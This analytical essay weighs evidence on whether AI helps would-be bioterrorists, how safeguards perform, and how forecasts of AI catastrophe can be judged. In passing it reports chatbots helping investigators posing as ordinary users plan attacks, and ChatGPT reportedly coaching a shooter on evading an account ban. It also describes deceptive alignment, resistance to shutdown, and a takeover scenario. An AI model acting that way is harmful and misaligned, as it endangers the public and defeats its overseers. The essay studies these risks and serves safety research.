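The small number of biological plots suggests that few people want to carry out such an attack, or that few think they could. If the second reason matters more, AI could increase the number of attempts by making an attack seem feasible. The table also shows that most biological plotters never used a weapon, but it doesn't show whether they gave up, failed in the laboratory or were arrested.

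Police and regulators have clearly stopped some attempts. The material was recovered in 19 of 23 known thefts or illegal transfers of the most dangerous nuclear materials, though the true share may be lower because undetected thefts aren't counted. In August, police in Montreal also arrested a teenager who allegedly used AI and was suspected of planning a school attack, according to the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026).

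Chemical attacks, 11 of them large, are more common than biological ones, so a rise in their number would become visible sooner. This makes them a reasonable place to look first for an effect of AI.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that researchers should study every step towards a biological attack, including access to materials, skills and laboratories, and not just what AI models know about biology. The largest trial of laboratory skills since then took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and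 the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests, so classifiers can't explain the result. This is the best evidence that in mid-2025 the main obstacle for novices was their own lack of skill or the weakness of the models, rather than classifiers.

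AI may still have helped. People with AI did somewhat better at four of the five tasks. Combining the evidence from all five, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. But the organizers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which spared participants some of the obstacles a real attacker would face.

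Most forecasters had expected AI to help much more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median forecast was that 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it would complete the core tasks. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak.

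Researchers at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organization RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models and reported that the models often gave wrong advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The original analysis suggested that 56 people with AI had reached the hands-on part of one task with a workable approach, and that 12 of them succeeded. The new analysis found that only 29 had a workable approach, which raises the success rate for that part from 21% to as much as 41%. It also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. If this is right, model quality was part of the barrier in 2025, and that part is disappearing.

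Other SecureBio scientists go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. However, a low success rate among novices still offers some protection when very few people try. At a 5% success rate, we would expect fewer than one success from 10 plotters but 500 from 10,000.

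### Planning and answering questions

AI helps more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and design problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had attempted. Only some participants were assigned at random, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

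In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed, despite the models' safeguards. This is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the safeguards would have failed against an attacker. Much of the biology in such tests also has legitimate uses, so a developer might reasonably want its model to answer questions about it.

In Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues tested attack plans instead of answers. They recruited 527 people with limited scientific training. Some wrote plans using only the internet, some used an unreleased model, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. The study's criteria for a significant advantage required a clear improvement in both plans written from scratch and revised plans. The model did not meet those criteria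 for biological, chemical or nuclear plans.

The model did give a significant advantage for radiological plans. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters and repeated the test, and the advantage fell below the study's threshold. This comes closer than the other trials to measuring what safeguards do, because it compares the model's help before and after the changes. But Amazon was evaluating its own product, and nobody can know whether the plans would have worked. Among the graders, technical experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while experts on terrorist operations gave them about 20%.

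All of these trials studied people with little training, who may not be the main concern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that someone with a basic university education in biology may gain more from AI than a novice, because they can ask more precise questions and recognize bad answers. Gupta and colleagues excluded skilled people on the grounds that such people could already plan an attack without AI. That is reasonable for experts, but many people fall between novice and expert, and a trial that excludes them could miss most of the uplift.

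The models have also improved since the trial in Massachusetts. In April 2026, SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on its tests of biological knowledge. Weak models are therefore a much better explanation for the absence of attacks from 2023 to 2025 than for their absence in 2026.

### The safeguards of 2025 and the banned accounts

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under "AI Safety Level 3", a stricter set of protections aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One reason was the results of its own planning trials. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, people with Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as people without it, though each group had only 8 to 10 people. In July OpenAI applied similar protections to its ChatGPT agent as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause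 severe biological harm.

If these safeguards were the main reason for the absence of attacks, we might expect some attacks to have occurred before developers introduced them. By then, ChatGPT had been public for two and a half years with weaker protections, and nobody is known to have used it for a mass-casualty attack. But those earlier models were also less useful to an attacker, so we can't infer from their record what would have happened if developers had released the models of 2026 without the new safeguards.

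The safeguards also have gaps. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best systems refused more than 90%. These rates don't measure the share of attacks that safeguards prevent. People can rephrase a refused request, but a real project would require many answers, and repeated attempts give the developer more chances to notice. In November, Meyer (2026) reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that four leading chatbots had helped federal investigators posing as ordinary users plan such attacks.

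Developers' reports of banned accounts show who asks for help with potentially dangerous research. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). Anthropic blocked them. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) notes that the users had hidden which countries they were in. Hiding a location is suspicious, but people also do it to use services that aren't offered where they are.

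Elgan (2026) went much further in *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI*, presenting the report as evidence that the danger had already arrived, but research that could support a weapon is not itself a weapon. Counting the five cases as averted attacks would be equally wrong, because blocked attempts overstate the harm averted. The cases are better evidence that trained scientists seek this kind of help, which makes the lack of trials with trained people more worrying.

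The Tumbler Ridge case shows why banning an account doesn't mean an attack was prevented. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months before the shooting but had not told the police. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) says that ChatGPT reportedly gave the attacker tips for avoiding another ban. If the shooting had never happened, the ban might have looked like a success for the safeguards.

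### Open-weight models as a comparison group

Open-weight models are the closest thing to a comparison group, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. If refusals by Claude and ChatGPT were the main barrier to an attack, a determined attacker could get around them by downloading an open-weight model.

Using an open-weight model to avoid safeguards was not much of an option in early 2025, when even the leading closed models were only beginning to worry their developers. But the best open-weight models are now only months behind the leaders, so by late 2026 anyone can very probably download a model at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was at its release. The absence of a known attack with such a model is some evidence that willingness, skill or materials are still major barriers.

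The absence of attacks isn't strong evidence, because these models have been available for only a short time and an attack could take a year or more to prepare. People who use a downloaded model also leave no records with its developer. If someone were using one to prepare an attack now, we would probably find out only from an arrest or the attack itself.

Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, released Beam on 16 October 2026, according to FutureSearch. Before the release, it commissioned a small trial comparing Beam with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial, in which twenty novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from one of the two models. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam.

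These scores suggest that open-weight models still give most novices little useful help, at least in five hours. However, the trial had no group without AI, because it was designed to test whether Beam would add to the risk from models already available. That is a sensible question for one company, but if every company asked only that, each new model could be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass, while the total risk kept growing.

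### What experts expected in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* tried to estimate the effects of AI and safeguards without waiting for an attack. In 2025 the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 skilled general forecasters, to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Such an epidemic would be far larger than an attack with 100 casualties. The table gives the experts' median answers.

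| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards on AI and screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. SecureBio and the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts implied that their estimate should then have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%, although they might instead have decided that the test was less informative than they had thought.

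In the experts' answers, a high score on a test raises the risk slightly more than half of all non-experts being able to make live influenza. This is odd, because the second condition is much more alarming. The trial in Massachusetts later showed how large the gap can be between test scores and what non-experts can do. The answers probably show that experts thought AI could multiply a small risk several times, but they are less reliable as a guide to which development would matter most.

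The last row of the table shows that the experts thought safeguards could lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase from 0.3%. But those safeguards included requiring leading models to stay closed, so that nobody could download them, and requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Powerful open-weight models are available, so the 0.4% estimate doesn't apply to 2026. The forecast also doesn't separate the benefit of AI companies' safeguards from the benefit of DNA suppliers' screening.

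Even if these estimates were exactly right, confirming them would take a very long time. Three years would pass without such an epidemic 96% of the time at a risk of 1.25% a year, and 99% of the time at 0.4% a year. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the deaths that lone attackers might cause by starting epidemics, and it too emphasizes the need for better evidence for such numbers.

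### How little three quiet years prove

The same problem arises with smaller and more frequent attacks. Suppose that without AI there would be one mass-casualty attack every 20 years on average, and that AI triples the rate. If attacks happen independently at a constant rate r, the chance of none in t years is:

P(no attack) = e^(−rt)

If AI has no effect, r is 0.05 a year, and the chance of three years without an attack is 86%. If AI triples the rate to 0.15, the chance is still 64%. The last column of the table shows what probability someone who started at 50% should assign to the tripling after each period without an attack.

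| Years without an attack | Chance if AI has no effect | Chance if AI triples the rate | Belief that AI triples the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 64% | 43% |
| 10 | 61% | 22% | 27% |
| 20 | 37% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 22% | 1% | 5% |

Three years without an attack should therefore lower the belief only from 50% to 43%. It would take about 30 years to come close to settling the question, and the AI models of 2056 will have little in common with today's.

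Even 30 years without an attack would not show whether safeguards had worked. If AI would have tripled the rate of attacks but safeguards brought it back to its original level of one every 20 years, such a period would be just as likely as if AI had never affected the rate.

An attack would also be weaker evidence that AI increases the risk than many people would assume. The chance of at least one attack in three years is 14% if AI has no effect and 36% if it triples the rate. A single attack should therefore raise someone's confidence that AI triples the rate from 50% to about 72%, unless investigators also found out what the attacker had learned from AI.

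### Data that developers could publish

Serious plots are more common than successful attacks, so researchers could learn much faster by counting plots. If there were normally three serious biological plots a year and AI raised this to nine, a single year's count would indicate the correct rate about nine times out of ten. The count would have to use the same definition of a serious plot every year and allow for police searching harder after warnings about AI.

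Developers could help by having independent experts assess the apparent intention, skill and progress of each suspicious account's user. Developers could then work with police to learn whether the person gave up, opened another account, switched to an open-weight model or tried to buy materials. They should also report the cases their safeguards missed, including those they learn about only after an arrest. Some of this information could help attackers, so an independent auditor might have to hold the details and publish only the totals.

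The effect of safeguards is easier to measure in a trial. Researchers could randomly assign people to use the internet alone, a model without safeguards, or the same model with safeguards. The difference between the first two groups would show how much the model helps, and the difference between the last two would show how much of that help the safeguards remove. Researchers could repeat the trial with each major model, using harmless stand-in tasks and including some trained biologists, to see whether skill is still a barrier as the models improve.

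Developers already publish some test results, but often in forms that others can't compare. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found no company's report met a proposed standard for describing chemical and biological tests. A common standard would let researchers see whether a fall in uplift came from better safeguards or from an easier test.

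## How should people be judged when their warnings were acted on?

When people act on a warning and no disaster follows, the person who gave it can say that the response prevented the disaster. If we always accept that claim, no warning can be counted as wrong, and we learn nothing from a forecaster's record. If we never accept it, the people whose warnings worked best will have the worst records, as intelligence agencies have found. Judging forecasters fairly therefore requires a way to tell whether the response prevented the disaster.

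The excuse also influences what people recommend. Quiggin, the economist who thought most Y2K spending was wasted, argued that the two sides faced very different personal risks. Managers who wanted to repair everything could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. Those who wanted to fix systems only after they failed would get little thanks for saving money and risked blame for any serious failure, even one that Y2K hadn't caused.

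Suppose full repairs would cost a firm $10 million. Waiting would cost $1 million in small fixes and carry a 2% chance of a $50 million failure, for an expected cost of $2 million. The firm should wait, but a manager who waits has a 2% chance of losing their job and can avoid that risk by ordering the repairs.

Quiggin thought American law made this worse, because jurors are hard on organizations that ignore a known risk, however small. A firm that skipped the repairs and then had a system fail was almost certain to lose in court, whereas nobody sued over unnecessary repairs. He thought this helped explain why the English-speaking countries, which have similar legal traditions, responded to Y2K so extensively. People who predicted the end of civilization also made it easier to support full repairs, because officials could present themselves as the sensible center and dismiss "fix on failure"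 as the opposite extreme.

This explains how organizations could overspend without anyone lying, but it doesn't show that they did. Managers would have had the same incentives if the bug had been deadly. Caution can also draw ridicule, as when people mocked Portugal's government for closing schools before Storm Charles.

Quiggin proposed a proper evaluation after the event and an official skeptic, like the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate", who collected evidence against candidates for sainthood. Pope John Paul II abolished that office in 1983 and then created more saints than all his predecessors since the sixteenth century combined. Quiggin took this as a sign that the office had been a real obstacle, though the pope may have abolished it because he already wanted more saints. He doubted that either remedy would have prevented the overspending on Y2K, but thought they might have reduced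 it.

### Excuses after failed forecasts

Over almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to estimate the chances of political and economic events, then studied how they explained their mistakes. Collins summarizes their excuses in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. People who gave false alarms or false reassurance can both use them.

| Excuse | After a false alarm | After false reassurance |
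|---|---|---|
| "Almost right" | "It very nearly happened." | "It would have been fine but for one careless operator." |
| "Right but early" | "It's still coming." | "The technology will stall next year instead." |
| "The right mistake" | "Better safe than sorry." | "Better a small loss than a panic." |

Tetlock's experts often said that their own failed forecasts had been near misses, but almost none made the same allowance for other people. Many also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had. The experts who explained everything with one big idea scored worst, even after Tetlock adjusted the scoring to allow for their excuses. When events surprised these experts, they changed their beliefs by only 19% of the amount Bayes' rule required, compared with 59% for experts who drew on many ideas.

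AI skeptics have also used the "right but early" defense. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checked forecasts by Zitron, a widely cited critic of the AI industry, and found that they had generally failed. For example, Zitron had ridiculed Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot, which then reached 750 million. Some of his defenders replied that he "isn't wrong, he's just early". Others denied that he had made the forecasts, or pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been wrong as well. These forecasts were about business and technical progress, not danger, but someone who had wrongly called AI safe could make the same excuses.

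Luu also discusses the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass starvation in his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* and wrote that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. India's food production then rose so quickly that people ate more on average even as the population doubled. In 2015, Ehrlich said that his language would be "even more apocalyptic today". Luu would have guessed that he would take credit for inspiring the increase in food production.

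Someone who says that no response can work can't later claim that the response to their warning worked. Ehrlich would have found it hard to justify taking credit, because he had called food aid to India hopeless and wanted to end it.

### A test for both sides

A forecaster's excuse can still be true, since some predicted disasters do nearly happen and some warnings do prevent harm. Both sides could agree on the following five questions before they know the answers, because the answer to each could support either side.

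| Question | Supports "it was prevented" | Supports "it was never going to happen" |
|---|---|---|
| Did the forecaster state the condition beforehand? | The warning said what would happen if nobody acted | The "if" appeared only after the quiet outcome |
| Was the response large and early enough? | Most of those at risk acted in time | Few people acted, or they acted too late |
| Did the mechanism appear in tests or near misses? | Unprotected systems failed in realistic tests | They kept working |
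| Did harm occur where the response was missing? | Unprotected places suffered more | They did just as well |
| Did the warning cause the response? | People acted soon after it and because of it | They were already acting, or had other reasons |

On the first question, the Imperial College team did well because its report stated the condition behind its figure of 510,000 deaths. John Koskinen, who ran the American Y2K program, also did well. In January 2000, he said that the world as we knew it would have ended without the later repairs. Quiggin notes that he had consistently said so before, though the timing makes the claim sound like an excuse.

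The answer to the second question can be enough to rule out prevention. The ban on AI voices in automated calls, for example, came after the fake Biden call, so it could not have prevented that call. The answer to the third can show that a threat was possible but not how much damage it would have done, as with the Y2K tests.

The fourth question is usually the most informative, because answering it means comparing what happened with and without a response. Criminals seem to have done little with the freely available copies of GPT-2, which is strong evidence against the claim that withholding the original prevented much harm. The main threat to this kind of comparison is spillover, where the response in some places also affects outcomes in places that did not respond.

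The fifth question is who deserves credit, which is separate from whether the threat was real. The analysts who feared an Egyptian attack in May 1973 may have been right about the threat without having prevented an attack.

Counting the favorable answers would therefore be a mistake. A forecaster can do well on four questions and still have prevented nothing, because the warning came too late for anyone to act. If the whole world responded at once, the fourth question may have no answer, in which case neither side should claim to have won.

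### Which false alarms count?

Which warnings count as false alarms depends heavily on the definition. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 health and environmental cases that critics had called false alarms or overregulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the warning and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk didn't exist. Four cases met both conditions: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease. About a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain, and another third were unresolved.

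Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with real dangers that governments ignored. But their strict definition makes false alarms hard to find, because it excludes every unresolved case. It also leaves out warnings that regulators didn't act on, such as the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism. That makes sense when judging regulators, but anyone judging the people who gave the warnings should count such claims too.

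*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticized an earlier version of the audit for calling some risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. In some cases, the auditors treated a disputed statistical association as proof of causation, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as fact. By such criteria, a nonexistent risk could count as real. Critics can make the opposite mistake by treating every unproven danger as a false alarm. The safest course is to agree on the definition, and on who will apply it, before anyone sorts the cases.

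### Accuracy, influence and cost

People should be judged separately on whether they were right about the danger, whether they changed what others did, and whether the benefits of the response outweighed its drawbacks. Either of the first two can be true without the other. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, for example, looks exaggerated but did influence other developers.

Accuracy often has several parts. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote that worrying about AI might be a serious wrong turn for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. The people he had doubted foresaw that AI would become hugely important, and he now trusts their forecasts much more. But he says his mistake was not a failure to share their exact views of the danger,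 which they disagreed about among themselves.

Matthews also cites a 2024 report that projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, when the total was heading for $650–700 billion. The projection suggests that the report's author understood how fast the industry would grow. That is a reason to take the author's other forecasts seriously, but it doesn't test any forecast of a catastrophe.

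Influence is harder to establish. A commenter on a forum copy of the essay *the ai people have been right a lot* argues that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had already made dangerous AI a familiar idea, so public figures might have started to worry about it once chatbots improved, even if nobody had campaigned on AI safety. The commenter had also seen no strong evidence that the AI safety movement's direct work had reduced the risk.

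A warning can make things worse. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that a decade of talk about extinction mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because it persuaded investors that AI was important. He does not estimate how much they would have invested otherwise, and AI products that people pay for would have attracted money anyway. But if he is even partly right, an account of what the warnings achieved must subtract the danger they added.

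Whether a response was worth it depends on what people knew when they chose it. Suppose a warning gives a 10% chance of a $1 billion loss, and a $20 million response would halve that chance. The response is worth buying because it saves an expected $50 million, even though there was a 90% chance that nothing would have happened without it. An accurate warning can also lead to a response that costs more than the harm. A response can also do harm of its own. The response to the 1976 swine flu warning, for example, caused some deaths.

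### Ten warnings and no disasters

The first section showed that one quiet outcome after a strong response proves little. A record of many warnings can prove much more. Suppose a forecaster gives ten independent warnings, each with a 30% chance of disaster if nobody responds, and none of the disasters happens. If nobody responded and the forecaster's numbers were right, the chance of this is:

0.7¹⁰ = 0.028, or about 3%

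If people responded each time and halved each risk to 15%, the chance is:

0.85¹⁰ = 0.197, or about 20%

The response makes a record without the predicted harms about seven times as likely, so it is a valid defense. But that record still counts against the forecaster when compared with a skeptic who thinks each risk was only 3% without a response.

| | Nobody responded | Responses halved each risk | Responses cut each risk by 90% |
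|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no disasters if the forecaster is right | 3% | 20% | 74% |
| Chance of no disasters if the skeptic is right | 74% | 86% | 97% |
| How strongly the record favors the skeptic | 26 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |

Someone who starts out believing them equally should therefore give the forecaster's numbers a 4% chance of being right if nobody responded to the warnings, and a 19% chance if the responses halved each risk. With responses that effective, 22 warnings that didn't come true are as much evidence against the forecaster as ten would be if nobody had responded.

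A forecaster can excuse the whole record by saying "we prevented it" only if nearly every response worked extremely well. The forecaster needs evidence for each of the ten claimed successes, such as the answers to the five questions. The excuse fails if the unprotected places were also fine all ten times.

The calculation also assumes that the warnings are independent. If all ten depend on the same mistaken theory, they are closer to one warning than to ten, and an event with a 30% chance fails to happen 70% of the time. Someone who warns about each new AI model may be making the same argument every time. The record must also be complete, because critics can make almost anyone look foolish by choosing ten failures from a hundred forecasts, and supporters can mislead in the same way by choosing ten successes.

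### Hubinger's warning and Marcus's reassurance

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), agreed that AI could kill all humans and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The next day Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, replied that AI "is not going to kill all humans by 2030".

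The two statements hardly conflict. If Hubinger's risk is 10% and spread evenly over ten years, about 4 percentage points of it fall before the end of 2030, so he would also give humanity about a 96% chance of surviving until then. If humanity is still alive on 1 January 2031, Marcus will have been right, and Hubinger's forecast will have lost very little credibility.

Neither Hubinger nor Marcus did well on the first of the five questions. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, but he didn't say how much higher the risk would be if developers stopped looking for one. His figure is best read as a prediction that allows for whatever people will do. Marcus didn't say whether his confidence depended on safeguards. If governments impose strict controls in 2027 and nothing terrible happens, Hubinger could credit the controls, while Marcus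 would need evidence that humanity would have survived without them.

It is too early to judge the size of the response, but people can already ask how the predicted harm would happen. Marcus, who accepts that AI has many real risks, objects that nobody has explained convincingly how a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, makes a similar complaint and adds that there is no evidence of AI improving itself without limit. Both are right to ask for the missing steps. AI already does part of its developers' research, so such self-improvement looks more plausible than Jones suggests, but much of the path from faster research to human extinction remains unexplained.

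Jones's argument is weaker when he says of earlier warnings, including one from 2023 about the risk of extinction, that "none of that has come to pass". The 2023 warning gave no date, so it can't have failed yet, but the missing date is also a good reason to give the people who issued it no credit for accuracy.

For the fourth question, extinction offers no comparison group, and nobody would be left to study the result. Researchers would have to study smaller harms instead, for example by checking whether AI systems with weaker safeguards more often act against their developers' instructions. For the fifth, the 37 million views of Hubinger's post measure only attention. Showing that the post caused a response would require evidence that a developer or government changed its plans because of it.

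### Writing down what would count as failure

Hubinger and Marcus could make their forecasts much easier to judge by adding a few sentences now. Hubinger could give separate probabilities for worlds with and without strict controls, and name a result that would make him halve his estimate. Marcus could give a probability instead of a flat denial, and say what he would accept as a sign that the danger was real. Extinction can't serve as the test, so both would have to choose earlier and more common events.

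A researcher who expects more capable AI systems to resist being shut down could write, "If independent testers find such resistance in fewer than one in 1,000 trials by the end of 2028, I was wrong." But developers might train their systems not to resist in response to the warning. The researcher should therefore specify that the testers will use versions without that training, and state what happens to the forecast if developers won't provide them. A skeptic could agree to the same test and name a rate of resistance that would show the skeptic was wrong.

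The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, shows that keeping such a record is practical. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them publicly. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The report grades itself, and its 48% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Still, it publishes its failures as well as its successes, which most commentators don't do.

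The failure condition must also be realistically possible. Luu left out Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, because almost any company that spends more than it earns will do one or the other. "Either there will be a disaster or our safeguards will have worked" and "either nothing will happen or someone will have been careless" have the same defect.

Forecasters could also agree in advance which excuses they would accept from their opponents. They could set how many years a skeptic may keep saying "I was only early", and how many people must have acted, and by when, for someone who gave a warning to say "we prevented it". Tetlock's experts were generous to themselves partly because they could decide this after they knew who needed the excuse.

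## Would an uneventful transition to advanced AI vindicate skeptics or safety work?

Suppose developers build AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything, and ten years later nothing terrible has happened. People who had called the danger exaggerated would say they had been right. AI safety researchers would say their work had succeeded. People who had predicted that everyone would die would find the outcome hardest to explain.

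### What each camp predicts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who studied the 2024 deepfakes, think AI is a powerful but ordinary technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an advanced AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user and does enormous harm. They compare the risk to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but it was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which.

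Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is about how organizations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible steals them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts a similar system in charge of something important. A cleverer system might behave well in tests and turn on people once it had enough power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception.

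"Safe by default" is therefore only a loose label for their view. They write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that they don't expect a smooth transition by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended against AI-assisted attacks. Narayanan wrote "We have work to do but we're on track" in *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference. They doubt that preventing a catastrophe requires extraordinary measures, such as government control over which models companies may release.

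Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book, they compare AI developers to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury was the poison. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven crews NASA later sent to land on the moon did so. AI developers can't trace bad behavior to its cause, so they retrain the system until the behavior becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares think a hostile superintelligence would leave no chance to learn from the mistake.

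Fewer people say outright that present safety work will be enough, though the leading companies act as if it might be. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes several layers of protection, so that if a danger gets past one, another may still stop it. Developers contain models during research, monitor them when staff use them, and add further protections on release. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power rely on, "an aspirational north star". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote, in the post that Marcus quotes, that his company was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Members of this camp mostly hope that the work will be good enough in time, and don't claim that it already is.

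Many people give some credence to both views. Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, the best-known extinction scenario. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) reports that he has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, so he thinks humanity will probably survive.

### What counts as "uneventful"?

A quiet decade can test these views only if people agree on when it starts and which events would mean it wasn't quiet. Its length matters because some disaster scenarios begin well. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, as Pinker recounts, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment, cures most diseases and ends poverty, and then kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. This scenario predicts a few good years, so they can't count as evidence against it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly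 accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology.

One possible definition covers the ten years after independent testers first judge that an AI system outperforms leading experts at nearly all work done on a computer. The transition is uneventful if, during those years, no AI system acting against its developer's and user's intentions kills 1,000 people or takes power that people can't take back. Other numbers would also work if everyone accepted them beforehand. If governments stop development before this period begins, Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast remains untested, because they predicted disaster only if someone builds superintelligence.

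This definition leaves out a lot of suffering. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI could bring mass job losses in some occupations, more surveillance and greater concentration of power. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that "normal" wasn't meant to trivialize the task of adapting. A transition could therefore be miserable for millions of people and still fit their forecast. Researchers should count these harms separately, or each camp will include only the ones that support its case.

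Cases of misuse should also be counted separately. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to create a plague, after which AI companies argue that misuse was the real danger and that they must hurry to build better defenses. People could cite the same deaths to support opposite policies, so a panel should agree on how to classify such cases before one happens.

### Three hypotheses and one quiet decade

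Suppose someone starts with the beliefs in the table's second column. The numbers are invented, and "quiet" means uneventful by an agreed definition.

| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of quiet if true | Belief after quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is safe by default | 50% | 100% | 62% |
| AI is dangerous, but safety work mostly suffices | 30% | 90% | 33% |
| AI is dangerous, and safety work doesn't suffice | 20% | 20% | 5% |

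Out of 100 worlds, 50 + 27 + 4 = 81 are quiet. The last column gives each hypothesis's share of those 81. A quiet decade is strong evidence against the pessimists' hypothesis, which falls from 20% to 5%. But it is only weak evidence on whether the skeptics or the safety researchers are right. "Safe by default" was 1.67 times as likely as "safety work mostly suffices" beforehand and is 1.85 times as likely afterwards.

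Luck also accounts for some of the quiet worlds in the middle row. If dangerous AI causes no disaster 20% of the time even without safety work, safety work prevented a disaster in 21 of those 27 quiet worlds, or 26% of all quiet worlds.

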